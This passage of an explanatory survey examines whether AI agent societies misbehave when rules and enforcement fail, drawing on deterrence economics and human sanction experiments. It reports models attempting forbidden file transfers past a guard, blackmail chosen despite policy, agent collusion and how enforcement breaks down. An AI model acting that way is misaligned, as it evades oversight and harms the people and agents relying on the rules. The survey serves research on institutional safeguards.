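# Institutional collapse and misbehavior in societies of AI agents

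## What institutions do for agents, and the ways they can fail

Institutional collapse in a society of AI agents happens when the rules and the bodies that apply them stop influencing what the agents do. The rules may still exist in writing. Researchers study whether agents then misbehave, and whether the collapse is the cause.

Suppose ten agents live in a simulated town, each with a store of coins and food and an instruction not to steal. A tribunal receives complaints, checks them against a log of everyone's actions and fines the thieves. For two weeks there is almost no theft, and then the tribunal stops working. If the agents still don't steal, something else was restraining them, perhaps the underlying model's training or habits they formed while the tribunal was working. If thefts begin, the tribunal may have been preventing them, but food may also have run short that week, or a wave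 of thefts may have caused the tribunal to fail.

### Agents, rules and sanctions

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly toward a goal, through tools or messages, with some memory of what has happened. Agents that share an environment, rules and consequences over many rounds form an agent society. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) define the term more strictly in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They require objectives that belong to each agent and can conflict with the system's, rules and governance, autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact, and they conclude that nobody has yet built a society that meets all four conditions. The looser definition includes controlled experiments with as few as three agents. Their reason for requiring rules also applies to this looser definition, since agents that exchange messages across the open internet, with no common protocol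 and no way to settle disputes, may interact all day without forming a collective.

An institution is a set of rules and the procedures and actors that make, apply and enforce them. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a software layer that gives agents the rules that apply, records who may do what, and determines what happens after it blocks an action. Enforcement means detecting violations and sanctioning the agents that commit them. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine, exclusion or removal.

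A norm is a shared expectation about what others do and what they think one ought to do. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built agents that sometimes have to break traffic rules in an emergency. They take these two expectations from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and score them separately, because the two can differ. After three thefts in plain view, an agent has good grounds to expect a fourth, even if everyone in town still condemns stealing. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) separate norms from rules with a grammar that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for human institutions. "Agents must not steal" is a norm, and adding "or else the tribunal fines them ten coins" makes it a rule.

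Internalized compliance means following a rule when no outside consequence depends on it. Good conduct under a working tribunal can't show whether an agent has internalized a rule. In Abdullah X's experiments, a model had to route restricted files without passing them to an outside organization. A detailed written rule and a software guard each ended all violations. The model never attempted a forbidden transfer under the written rule, but with the guard it still attempted them in about 13% of runs, and the guard blocked every attempt. If the guard were switched off, such attempts would presumably succeed.

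### The public goods game and the commons

Economists use the public goods game to study conflicts between private and common interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses a three-player version with payoffs equivalent to these. Each player has one coin and either keeps it or pays it into a pot, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three. Everyone ends with 1.5 coins if all three pay, and with 1 if all three keep. A player who keeps while the other two pay ends with 2 coins, and the others end with 1 each. A coin paid in returns only half a coin to the payer, so keeping is worth half a coin more whatever the others do. Benefiting from others' payments while paying little or nothing is called free-riding. With no institution to change the payoffs, every model defected throughout the study's social dilemmas,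 though the models had been instructed to pursue their own gain.

Pierucci and colleagues model an institution by subtracting from an agent's original payoff the sanction its action attracts. Once the sanction exceeds the largest gain available from breaking the rule, no agent profits by breaking it alone. In the three-player game, any fine above half a coin is enough if it is certain to be imposed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), following Ostrom, similarly holds that institutions sustain cooperation at scale by making it individually rational.

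A commons is a shared resource that its users ruin if together they take too much. Suppose the ten agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next season. If each takes 5, they leave 50, and the lake refills. If one agent takes 7 in the first season and everyone then goes back to 5, the lake refills only to 96, then to 92, 84, 68 and 36, and in the sixth season it cannot supply the catch. The two extra fish lead to this collapse because nobody cuts back afterward. Damage to a commons compounds, unlike damage in a one-round public goods game, which ends with the round, so an institution that fails even briefly may recover too late.

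### Four ways of failing

The tribunal's fine deters theft only if someone notices the theft, judges it correctly and collects the fine. Pierucci and colleagues call these steps monitoring, adjudication and enforcement. An institution can lose them through withdrawal, corruption, disuse or overload, and each leaves the agents in a different situation.

Withdrawal is the simplest failure and the easiest to stage in an experiment. When the operator shuts down the tribunal, the expected penalty for theft drops to zero for all ten agents at once.

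A corrupt tribunal still hears cases and imposes fines, but its fines no longer depend on who stole. A judge might take bribes, or a faction might take control of the tribunal and use it against rivals. Honest agents may now pay fines too, which gives them less reason to stay honest. Corruption can therefore be worse than withdrawal, at least for agents who obey the rules.

The tribunal can fail through disuse, when it is open and fair but nobody files a complaint. Filing takes time and may invite retaliation, while the whole town benefits from deterring a thief, so reporting theft is itself a kind of public goods game. An observer who checks only whether the tribunal exists will miss this failure.

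A tribunal can stop deterring theft when it has too many cases to hear. Suppose it can hear two cases a day, picked at random, the fine is 10 coins, and a theft brings in 4. At two thefts a day, every thief is fined and loses money. At five a day, only two thieves in five are fined, so the average fine is 4 coins and theft breaks even. Beyond that, theft is profitable, and each additional theft lowers the chance that any given thief is fined. Growth alone can cause this overload. The work of monitoring rises in proportion to the number of agents, as Pierucci and colleagues note, so a tribunal with fixed capacity may fall behind even if agents are no more dishonest than before.

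### What a study compares, and what caused what

A town that never had a tribunal differs from one that lost its tribunal and from one whose tribunal works badly, but studies often use one of these cases to draw conclusions about another. Agents that never had a tribunal have only their training and instructions to go on. Agents that lost one also remember its rulings, and may still hold expectations about each other, helpful or harmful, that they formed under it. Agents under a bad tribunal still have to take it into account when they act.

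Abdullah X's results show how much the choice of comparison matters. The model broke the file rule in 12% of runs with no institution, in about 6% with a guard that relied on a label the model could change, and in 0% with a guard that traced each file's original permissions. In that workflow, the flawed guard did better than no institution but worse than the sound guard. No run removed a guard after the model had worked under it, so the results don't show what happens when an institution is lost.

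A removal experiment takes a working institution away partway through and measures what changes. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), an early example that predates language-model agents, used a planning agent to promote cooperation among artificial learners, then turned the planner off. In some games the cooperation lasted. Such tests are still rare. Yehia and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of enforcement in language-model societies and found none that examines whether compliance recovers after enforcement disappears mid-simulation.

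Even when collapse and misbehavior clearly occur together, there are three possible causal explanations. Collapse may cause misbehavior, as when a tribunal closes and thefts follow. Misbehavior may cause collapse, as when a run of thefts overwhelms the tribunal. Or each may worsen the other, and the order of events in a log may not reveal which one started the cycle.

The remaining explanation is that a third factor causes both. Scarcity is an obvious candidate. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) put five agents in a simulated fishery and let them write and vote on their own rules. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of runs in which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the catch could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. Someone who saw only the runs with too few fish might blame bad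 institutions for deaths that the shortage had made hard to avoid. The choice of model is another candidate. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave simulated towns the same roles and rules but different models, and the outcomes ranged from stable government to population collapse.

An experimenter can rule out much of this by closing the tribunal on a randomly chosen date, so that neither earlier thefts nor a food shortage can have caused the closure. Towns that keep their tribunal over the same period show how much theft would have happened anyway.

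### Institutions or dispositions

The question matters because researchers disagree about where to direct their effort. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues), a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that safety research should evaluate the model inside its institution. Its argument starts from the codebases, databases and computing power that agents share, which it calls artificial commons. Individually aligned agents, each behaving as its developers intend, can still free-ride on these resources or exhaust them. The paper does not ask for more punishment, and it distinguishes a sanction from the functions that make it intelligible, legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

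Pierucci and colleagues, who developed the Institutional AI framework, argue that capable models can acquire goals their developers never intended, and that they override trained constraints when those constraints get in the way. As evidence of such overriding, they cite simulations in which models chose blackmail while acknowledging that it violated policy. They also argue that agents that pass every test individually can gradually begin to collude as a group. They propose a public set of rules outside the agents, with automatic monitoring and graded penalties, so that obeying is in an agent's interest whatever its goals are.

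They also argue that checking rules scales better than checking agents. Checking agents from the inside means checking every pair for bad interactions, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred, while checking the rules is a job of fixed size. This argument holds only while the monitors catch violations and the penalties exceed the gains. They also doubt that AI agents have any reliable counterpart to human moral commitment, and their framework relies on formal sanctions alone. If they are right, nothing else restrains the agents when a tribunal fails, and agents should start stealing as soon as they can gain from it.

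*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic set of rules can prevent all loss of welfare among self-interested agents, because a rule can respond only to differences that can be detected. In the paper's example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can forbid them from contributing nothing, but it cannot enforce high effort because effort cannot be verified, so self-interested agents settle for low effort. The paper proves that whenever such gaps in what rules can detect have a certain structure, some loss of welfare remains under every available rule. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the assumed structure already includes situations in which self-interested agents will not settle on any best outcome. The paper acknowledges that the result fails where contracts can cover everything. Its importance therefore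 depends on how common the gaps are, and they are probably very common in open-ended settings, where a ban on theft, for example, does not cover an agent that borrows food and is slow to return it.

Their alternative is an agent that maximizes its own payoff plus the group's total multiplied by a weight, λ. In the three-player game, paying in costs the payer half a coin and raises the total by half a coin, so an agent pays once λ exceeds 1. A large enough fine makes an agent with λ at zero pay the same amount, so the two agents can't be told apart by their payments while the fine is in place. If the fine is removed, only the agent with λ above 1 keeps paying.

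The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, which also appeared at ICML 2026 and shares authors with the position paper, calls well-designed rules necessary. It also concedes that selfish agents will exploit prosocial ones unless something certifies which agents are cooperative. Whatever does the certifying would be an institution. On the other side, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) grants that collective alignment depends on the properties of individual models as well as on institutions.

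Experiments support both. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing the rules can alter collective outcomes even when agents' preferences, payoff instructions and identities stay the same. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three agents contribute to a shared target and varied only the rule for who is eliminated when contributions fall short. Changing it moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points within each of seven models. But the safest rule depended on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was safest for Gemini 3 Pro and least safe for four of the others. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models, despite instructions to cooperate, withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves, and that tiny incentives got them to help.

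*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) comes closest to measuring the disposition itself. Agents earned credits to pay for their own upkeep and chose how much work and pay went to another agent. In some runs, the prompt said the other agent would never learn of the choice. In others, it said future partners would see a record of it. GPT Sol 5.6 was more generous when its choices would be public, but publicity barely changed the behavior of Claude Fable 5.1, which already valued most other agents' credits as highly as its own. This suggests that a town of Fable agents might keep its rules after the tribunal closed, while a town of Sol agents might not. That forecast is uncertain, because Perrault and Wilder warn that changing how the prompt frames the task can dramatically alter what current models do.

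## Economic theory of why rules hold and how they unravel

Whether agents start stealing when a tribunal closes depends on what each would gain or lose by theft and on what each expects the others to do. Economists have modeled both for human societies. Their models show under what conditions a collapse would cause misbehavior, and whether reopening the tribunal would undo the damage. Because the models are deductions from assumptions, they can't show that collapse causes misbehavior in any actual society of agents.

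### Deterrence by fines

The simplest model comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968). A person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker uses no special theory of the criminal mind.

Suppose a violation brings a gain g, the enforcer catches it with probability p, and the fine is f. Violating then brings g − pf on average, and complying brings nothing extra. An agent that cares only about the average outcome complies when

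pf ≥ g.

In the town with the tribunal, a theft brings 4 coins and the fine is 10, so the tribunal has to catch at least 40% of thefts to keep theft from being profitable.

Different combinations of p and f can give the same average fine. A 40% chance of losing 10 coins and a 10% chance of losing 40 both cost 4 coins on average. Becker shows that the rare, heavy fine better deters an agent that dislikes risk, while the frequent, light one better deters an agent that likes it. For an agent indifferent to risk, only the product pf matters. Catching offenders costs more than raising a fine, so an enforcer facing such agents would save money by catching very few and imposing very large fines on them. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in the United States, which found that the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the size of the punishment. In his framework, this means that offenders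 on balance like risk. There is no obvious reason to expect language models to have a single attitude to risk, since Perrault and Wilder found that their choices are sensitive to how a prompt frames the task.

If the tribunal closes, p falls to zero and any profitable violation becomes worthwhile at once. If it reopens and catches the same share of thefts as before, the thefts stop at once, because the condition does not depend on the past. Deterrence alone therefore implies a collapse that is sudden and fully reversible. If thefts began only weeks after the closure, or continued after the reopening, the fine alone could not explain the timing.

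Becker's full model includes a variable for everything else that affects offending, including law-abidingness acquired through education. A language model's training would belong in this variable, and its effect may be large. In Abdullah X's experiments, a detailed written rule was enough to stop a model from even attempting forbidden transfers. Models can also be less cooperative than their payoffs predict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, some models withheld help they could have given without any loss to themselves. The condition also doesn't account for fines that weaken the norm they support, an effect that experiments with people have examined.

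### Repeated dealings without a tribunal

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating themselves, by refusing to cooperate in future. For example, suppose two agents trade every day, and each can deliver or cheat. Each earns R = 3 if both deliver and P = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns T = 5 and the other earns 0. In a single meeting, an agent therefore earns more by cheating, whatever the other does.

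Now suppose that each agent delivers until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. Each values a coin tomorrow at δ coins today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It can also stand for the chance that the two will meet again. An agent that always delivers earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats today earns T now and P on every later day, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Delivering is at least as good when

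R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Cheating gains the agent 2 coins today but loses it 2 coins every day after, so cheating is unprofitable only if the agent gives the future enough weight. A similar calculation applies when strangers know an agent's past conduct by reputation.

Under this strategy, one act of cheating, even an accidental one, ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving strategy allows recovery but requires more patience. If the agents go back to delivering after two days of mutual cheating, the cheater gains 2 coins and loses 2δ + 2δ², so δ must be at least about 0.62. One day of punishment doesn't deter cheating for any δ below 1.

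All of this requires agents to remember who cheated and not to know when their dealings will end. If two agents know which meeting is their last, both will cheat at it. Neither then has a reason to deliver at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting, back to the first. Language-model agents often work with limited memory and a fixed number of turns. An agent whose memory the operator clears between tasks may have almost no future gains to lose by cheating, even if its instructions tell it to be patient.

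### When violators outnumber the enforcers

The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but in Becker's model the cost of enforcement rises with the number of offenses. So p falls as violations spread if the enforcement budget is fixed, as happened with the overloaded tribunal.

In a made-up example, ten agents can each gain 4 coins by violating a rule. The fine is 11 coins, and the tribunal can fine up to K violators a round, picked at random. With m violators, each has a K/m chance of being fined, or is certain to be fined if m is no larger than K. Violating is profitable on average when 11K/m is less than 4, or m is greater than 2.75K. The table gives a violator's average gain or loss in coins.

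| Violators | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −3.3 | −7.0 |
| 5 | +1.8 | −0.4 | −4.8 |
| 6 | +2.2 | +0.3 | −3.3 |
| 10 | +2.9 | +1.8 | −0.4 |

With K = 2, violating is profitable once six or more agents violate. Full compliance is stable because a lone violator loses 7 coins. Full violation is also stable, since each agent then gains 1.8 coins on average by violating. Two towns with the same rule, fine and budget could therefore behave in opposite ways.

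Restoring compliance takes more enforcement capacity than keeping it. When everyone complies, one fine a round (K = 1) is enough to keep it that way, because a lone violator is certain to pay. Once all ten agents violate, three fines a round still leave each of them an average gain of 0.7, and it takes four to make violation unprofitable. A town that loses its tribunal for a few rounds and then gets it back at K = 2 may therefore stay lawless. This is a reason for experimenters to test whether compliance recovers when enforcement returns, as well as what happens when enforcement is removed.

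Criminologists call this problem enforcement swamping. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post by Mark Kleiman on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarizes results he derived with Beau Kilmer. A temporary increase in enforcement capacity can permanently lower violations if it moves the system from its high-violation state to its low-violation state. More capacity can also lead to less punishment. In the example, a tribunal with K = 2 in a lawless town imposes two fines every round indefinitely, while one with K = 4 soon has no one left to fine.

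Kleiman and Kilmer also found that an enforcer that can't expand can get the same effect by concentrating the resources it has. Suppose the tribunal can impose only one fine a round and all ten agents violate. It publishes a list of their names and always fines the violator highest on the list. The first agent is now certain to be fined, so it complies. That makes the fine certain for the next agent, which complies too, and within about ten rounds all ten comply. The research report *When Brute Force Fails* recommends concentrating enforcement by offense, offender, and time and place, and warning offenders directly. The method depends on agents believing the warning, so a tribunal that skipped a name on its list would probably lose the effect.

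Mistakes can also start a collapse. Suppose each agent violates by accident in 5% of rounds and otherwise copies whichever action had the higher payoff in the previous round. With K = 1, three accidents in the same round are enough to lead the whole town to violate. That happens in about 1.2% of rounds, so the chance of a collapse within 100 rounds is about two in three. With K = 2, a collapse takes six accidents in the same round, which happens in about three rounds in a million.

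Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, studied this kind of accident in a model of firms and a regulator with a limited budget. Prosecution is costly, so the regulator can credibly threaten a harsh penalty only while few firms break the rule, and errors by firms can switch the economy from high compliance to low. Warnings make this much less likely, because a firm that broke the rule by mistake stops when warned, and the regulator saves its budget for firms that persist.

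The accident rates above assume that agents err independently, which may be the least safe assumption to apply to language models. Ten agents that run the same model on similar prompts may well make the same mistake in the same round. In the extreme case where they always err together, the town with K = 2 tips in 5% of rounds.

Violators may also adapt to enforcement. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a firm caught by the regulator can redesign its harmful conduct, and the regulator must then detect the new version. Below a certain level of investment, more AI monitoring may add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. The example has a similar threshold, since raising K from 2 to 3 in a lawless town produces more fines but no more compliance.

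### Who enforces against the enforcers

The models so far assume that the tribunal does its job. Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University and a former chief economist of the World Bank, challenges this assumption. In *Why are some laws ineffective and how do we make them work*, an extract from a 2018 book, he finds it puzzling that "ink on paper" should make drivers slow down, or make a traffic warden chase those who don't. According to LSE's *The Amartya Sen Lecture 2015 Law Economics and the Republic of Beliefs* (2015), Basu argued that a game between two citizens is an incomplete model of a fine because it omits the person who charges it.

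In *The Republic of Beliefs*, a lecture in Helsinki, Basu (2018) treats the official as a player in the game. Two citizens each choose whether to comply, and the official chooses between two actions that amount to ignoring violations or fining them. The table lists the citizens' payoffs, then the official's. Where only one citizen violates, the violator's payoff comes first.

| | Official ignores violations | Official fines violations |
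|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| One violates | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Both violate | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If both citizens comply and the official fines violations, nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. A citizen's payoff drops from 7 to 6 if they violate, and the official's drops from 1 to 0 if they stop fining. The same is true if both citizens violate and the official ignores it. A citizen who starts complying drops from 2 to 1, and so does an official who starts fining, perhaps because bribes stop coming in. Both outcomes were possible before the law existed, and passing it changes none of these payoffs.

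A law can change what people expect of each other. Basu compares this to a game in which two players who can't communicate must pick the same square out of ten. If one square is marked, both will probably choose it. A law works like that mark, or focal point. Citizens comply because they expect officials to fine them if they don't, and officials fine violators because everyone expects them to.

On this view, an institution can collapse overnight, even with its budget, staff and written rules intact, once everyone expects everyone else to stop following the rules. Recovery could in principle be just as quick, but citizens and officials would have to change their expectations together, because anyone who changes their behavior first loses out. Basu doubts that this happens easily.

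Software avoids part of the problem. A guard like the one Abdullah X built has no payoff of its own and blocks a forbidden transfer whether or not anyone expects it to, so it behaves like the automatic official of the older models. Basu's argument applies again when the judge is a language-model agent, or when somebody can be persuaded to switch the guard off.

### Punishment by the agents themselves

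A society can also enforce rules without officials. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, model a market with two buyers and a seller, where nobody can impose a fine. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller can save money by not delivering properly. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for one period.

Suppose a seller has two buyers, the price is 10, delivering properly costs the seller 5, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5. If only that buyer boycotts, the seller loses a profit of 5 in the next period, worth 4.5 today, so cheating still pays. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth 9 today, and cheating doesn't pay. The seller is therefore deterred only if the buyer who wasn't cheated also joins the boycott.

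The buyers also have to agree on what counts as a wrong. Each has private standards that the other can't observe, so one may object to a late delivery that the other would forgive. A public body that classifies conduct can solve this problem even if it has no power to punish anyone. Historical examples include merchant guilds and the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland.

A buyer that joins a boycott gives up a trade that is usually worth making, to show that the common standard still serves its interests. If it fails to boycott even once, the other buyer concludes that the standard no longer serves the first buyer and stops boycotting too. All punishment under that standard then ends, and the seller is free to cheat. To establish a standard, one buyer has to boycott alone for one period and again in the next, when the other buyer joins. The buyer that starts gives up more trade, so it will start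 only if the standard protects it against enough of the wrongs it cares about.

An order of this kind has to serve only the agents whose participation makes punishment effective. Hadfield and Weingast note that two members of an elite could sustain a standard that ignores wrongs done to a peasant. Low rates of punishable conduct in a society of AI agents could likewise hide harm to agents whose help isn't needed for enforcement.

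Two of the theory's assumptions fit language models poorly. Agents that run the same model may already agree on what counts as a wrong, which would make coordination easier than the theory assumes. But the theory also treats every missed punishment as a deliberate signal, when an agent may have lost track of an earlier message. If the other agents can't tell the difference, a memory failure could make the whole arrangement collapse.

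In a later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue that the rule of law is a state in which institutions, beliefs and behavior support one another, rather than something that resides in courts or police. They point to two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor and formerly socialist countries, often by introducing the institutions of rich democracies. If they are right, reopening a tribunal after a collapse restores only one part of what was lost.

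### Rules that conflict with norms

The economic historian Douglass North distinguished formal rules, such as constitutions and statutes, from informal ones, such as customs and codes of conduct. A government can change its formal rules overnight, but informal rules usually change slowly. After a formal institution collapses, custom may therefore keep people honest for a while, so that misbehavior spreads only gradually. Recovery may also be slow, because customs that formed during the lawless period can outlast it.

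Informal rules among language-model agents may be sturdier or more fragile than this, depending on their source. Dispositions from training change only if someone retrains the model, so events in the town don't affect them. Customs that agents form while living together exist only in their memories and message logs, so an operator can erase these customs instantly by replacing the agents.

Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, analyze what happens when a law conflicts with a norm. Their starting point is that authorities depend on other people to report violations. In the 2014 figures they cite, tips accounted for 42.2% of initial fraud detections and law enforcement agencies for 2.2%.

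In their model, each agent has a preferred level of some harmful behavior, such as tax evasion, and chooses its actual level before being randomly paired with another agent. Partners whose levels differ both lose, because it is hard to hide half of a transaction when the other side declares all of it. The law sets a maximum level. An agent that obeys the law will always report a partner that doesn't, since this brings the partner's behavior closer to its own and reduces the harm it suffers. An agent that breaks the law can't report its partner, because an investigation would expose it too, so the more agents break the law, the fewer can report violations.

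A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows how this differs from an overloaded tribunal. Ten agents each gain 4 coins by violating and pay 11 if someone reports them. Each meets one of the other nine at random, and only agents that haven't violated report. With six violators, each has a 4 in 9 chance of meeting a witness who will report it, and loses 0.9 coins on average. With seven, the chance falls to 3 in 9 and violating becomes profitable. When all ten violate, nobody reports, so hiring more judges doesn't help. To deter violations, the tribunal would have to discover at least 36% of them by itself. Here misbehavior causes the failure through disuse described in the previous section.

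In the full model, too, a high enough fine makes universal compliance the only equilibrium. Below that level, universal compliance is still possible, but so are equilibria in which everyone above some threshold breaks the law. In the most lawless of these, a slightly higher fine reduces the number of violators, but those who remain go further than before. This happens because they expect to get away with it only when they meet another violator, and the remaining violators are more extreme.

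Tightening a law can backfire by turning many agents into violators who no longer report others. After an abrupt change, lawlessness in one generation reduces reporting in the next, which leads to more lawlessness. Acemoglu and Jackson find that gradual tightening works better because behavior and expectations have time to adjust. An overly strict law can also weaken the enforcement of other laws. If a strict drug law makes most residents of a neighborhood offenders, they stop reporting thefts as well. Repealing or loosening the drug law might then reduce theft more than harsher penalties for thieves would.

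The model's main assumption may fail for AI agents. An operator can build a reporting channel that never examines the agent making the report, so violators could report each other safely. The model also leaves out retaliation against those who report, which could silence honest agents too.

### Institutions that last and institutions that wear out

Elinor Ostrom approached the problem from the opposite direction, by comparing fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations with others that had failed. Hadfield and Weingast credit this work with showing how users can manage a shared resource without a government to enforce the rules. Ostrom distilled eight design principles from the cases:

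- The boundaries of the resource and of the group that may use it are clear.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- Those affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Sanctions start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
- Users have cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to organize.
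- Larger systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

Several of these principles address failures in the models above. Monitors who answer to the users are a partial solution to Basu's problem. Small first sanctions allow for honest mistakes, as Nyborg and Telle's warnings do. Nested institutions can limit a collapse to one part of the society. But the principles come from comparing cases and describe what lasting institutions have in common. They don't show how quickly an institution fails if it loses one, or whether restoring it would help. They are also based on communities whose members share a livelihood and expect to stay, unlike a group of agents assembled for one task.

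In most of the models above, nobody has a reason to depart from an established equilibrium, so any change has to come from outside. Greif and Laitin (2004) point out in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* that an institution gradually alters the conditions it depends on, such as wealth, knowledge, or the size of different groups. They call these conditions quasi-parameters, because people treat them as fixed in the short run and small changes in them don't affect behavior. The institution reinforces itself if the changes widen the range of circumstances in which people would keep to the rules, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

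A tribunal funded by the fines it collects would undermine itself. Suppose it starts with enough money to fine four violators a round, and everyone complies. No fines come in, so its capacity shrinks to three, then two, then one. Behavior stays the same because a lone violator would still be certain to pay. When capacity reaches zero, all ten agents can violate in the next round. Greif and Laitin expect institutional change in general to follow this pattern, with slow, unnoticed erosion leading to a crisis that seems abrupt.

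What remains after the crisis depends partly on what the institution displaced. Greif and Laitin cite a study of France, where the state weakened local business associations when it began directing the economy. When a left-wing government tried to revive local enterprise in the 1980s, it found no associations left to work with. AI agents under an effective tribunal might similarly stop keeping track of who cheats. If the tribunal then closed, they could do worse than agents that never had one, at least until they relearned to punish cheats themselves.

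Greif and Laitin give three reasons why behavior persists while the conditions that support it weaken. People don't know all the relevant facts, they have limited attention, and they can't easily coordinate on something new. Language-model agents may differ on all three, since an agent with access to the tribunal's accounts could check them every round and tell all the others what it found. The agents might then act on the decline before the money ran out. Agents without such access would probably behave like the people in the theory. An experiment on them that ended while the tribunal could still impose one fine would record full compliance and miss the decline unless it also tracked the budget.

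## What people did when sanctions were removed

According to the economic models, thefts may begin immediately or gradually after a tribunal closes, and people who relied on the tribunal may do worse than people who never had one. Experimenters have tested these predictions on human volunteers since the 1990s, mostly with public goods games because a sanction can be removed between rounds.

### Groups that gained or lost punishment

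The best-known of these experiments is *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; journal version 2000), in which 112 students played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round. Each token put into the common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group as a whole gained 0.6.

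The students played ten rounds in which they could not punish each other and ten in which they could. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each member had contributed and could then assign points to one another. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. Players who cared only about money would never have paid to punish, so the option should have made no difference.

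In groups that stayed together, the average contribution was 17.0 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without it. By the last round, the gap had widened, with averages of 18.2 and 3.2. Players paid to punish low contributors. Someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round.

In some sessions, the experimenters allowed punishment at first and then removed it. Where they reshuffled the groups every round, contributions had held steady at around 12 tokens. They dropped in the first round without punishment and kept falling until they settled just below 2. Groups that stayed together also cut their contributions immediately. Becker's model predicts the immediate drop but not the slow decline after it, since the incentives changed only once. Fehr and Gächter's explanation is that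 many people cooperate only if others do, so they stop contributing when the selfish players stop.

Other sessions played in the reverse order, which makes it possible to compare groups that had lost punishment with groups that had never had it. Averaging the published figures by order of play gives these contributions for the rounds without punishment:

| | Had just lost punishment | Had never had it |
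|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Reshuffled groups, all ten rounds | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Ten rounds of higher contributions under punishment seem to have had almost no lasting effect, good or bad. But only four fixed groups lost punishment and six started without it, so the comparison would miss a modest effect. The players who lost punishment had also played ten more rounds than the others. Because the players punished each other, the experiment can't show what happens when people lose an outside body that punishes, like the tribunal.

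### Trust after a sanction ends

Groups that contribute the same amount can differ in how much their members trust each other. Mulder, van Daele and colleagues (2006) measured this trust in *Undermining trust and cooperation*. They used a procedure called Removing the Sanction, in which some participants play under a sanction that then ends and others never have one. In three experiments, participants who had experienced the sanction trusted their fellow group members less than those who had not. Where trust was initially high, the sanction also reduced cooperation.

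The proposed reason is that a sanction offers a second explanation for good behavior. If nobody steals when there is no fine, people will naturally conclude that their neighbors are honest, but if the fine is heavy, the neighbors may only be afraid of it. A group of honest people who removed their sanctions could therefore each expect the others to start stealing.

A sanctioning system can also make people feel that they need it. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found that people who already had such a system supported it strongly whatever feedback they received, and that having it made them more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. Mulder and colleagues suggest that installing such a system can have irreversible consequences.

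The evidence is less clear on whether the loss of trust makes people behave worse than if they had never had the sanction. In Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), groups cooperated less after a sanctioning system ended than groups that had never had one, and lower trust helped explain the difference. However, the system combined punishments with rewards, so the lower cooperation may have come from losing the rewards. In the same study, a moral appeal raised cooperation as much as the sanctions had, and its effect was more likely to last.

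Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) repeated the test with punishment alone, in a preregistered experiment on 200 students in Japan. For five rounds, half the groups played with an automatic 12-point fine for anyone who contributed less than 10 of their 20 points. A player lost 5 points by giving 10 instead of nothing, so the fine was more than large enough to deter. The experimenters then removed the fine and ran five more rounds.

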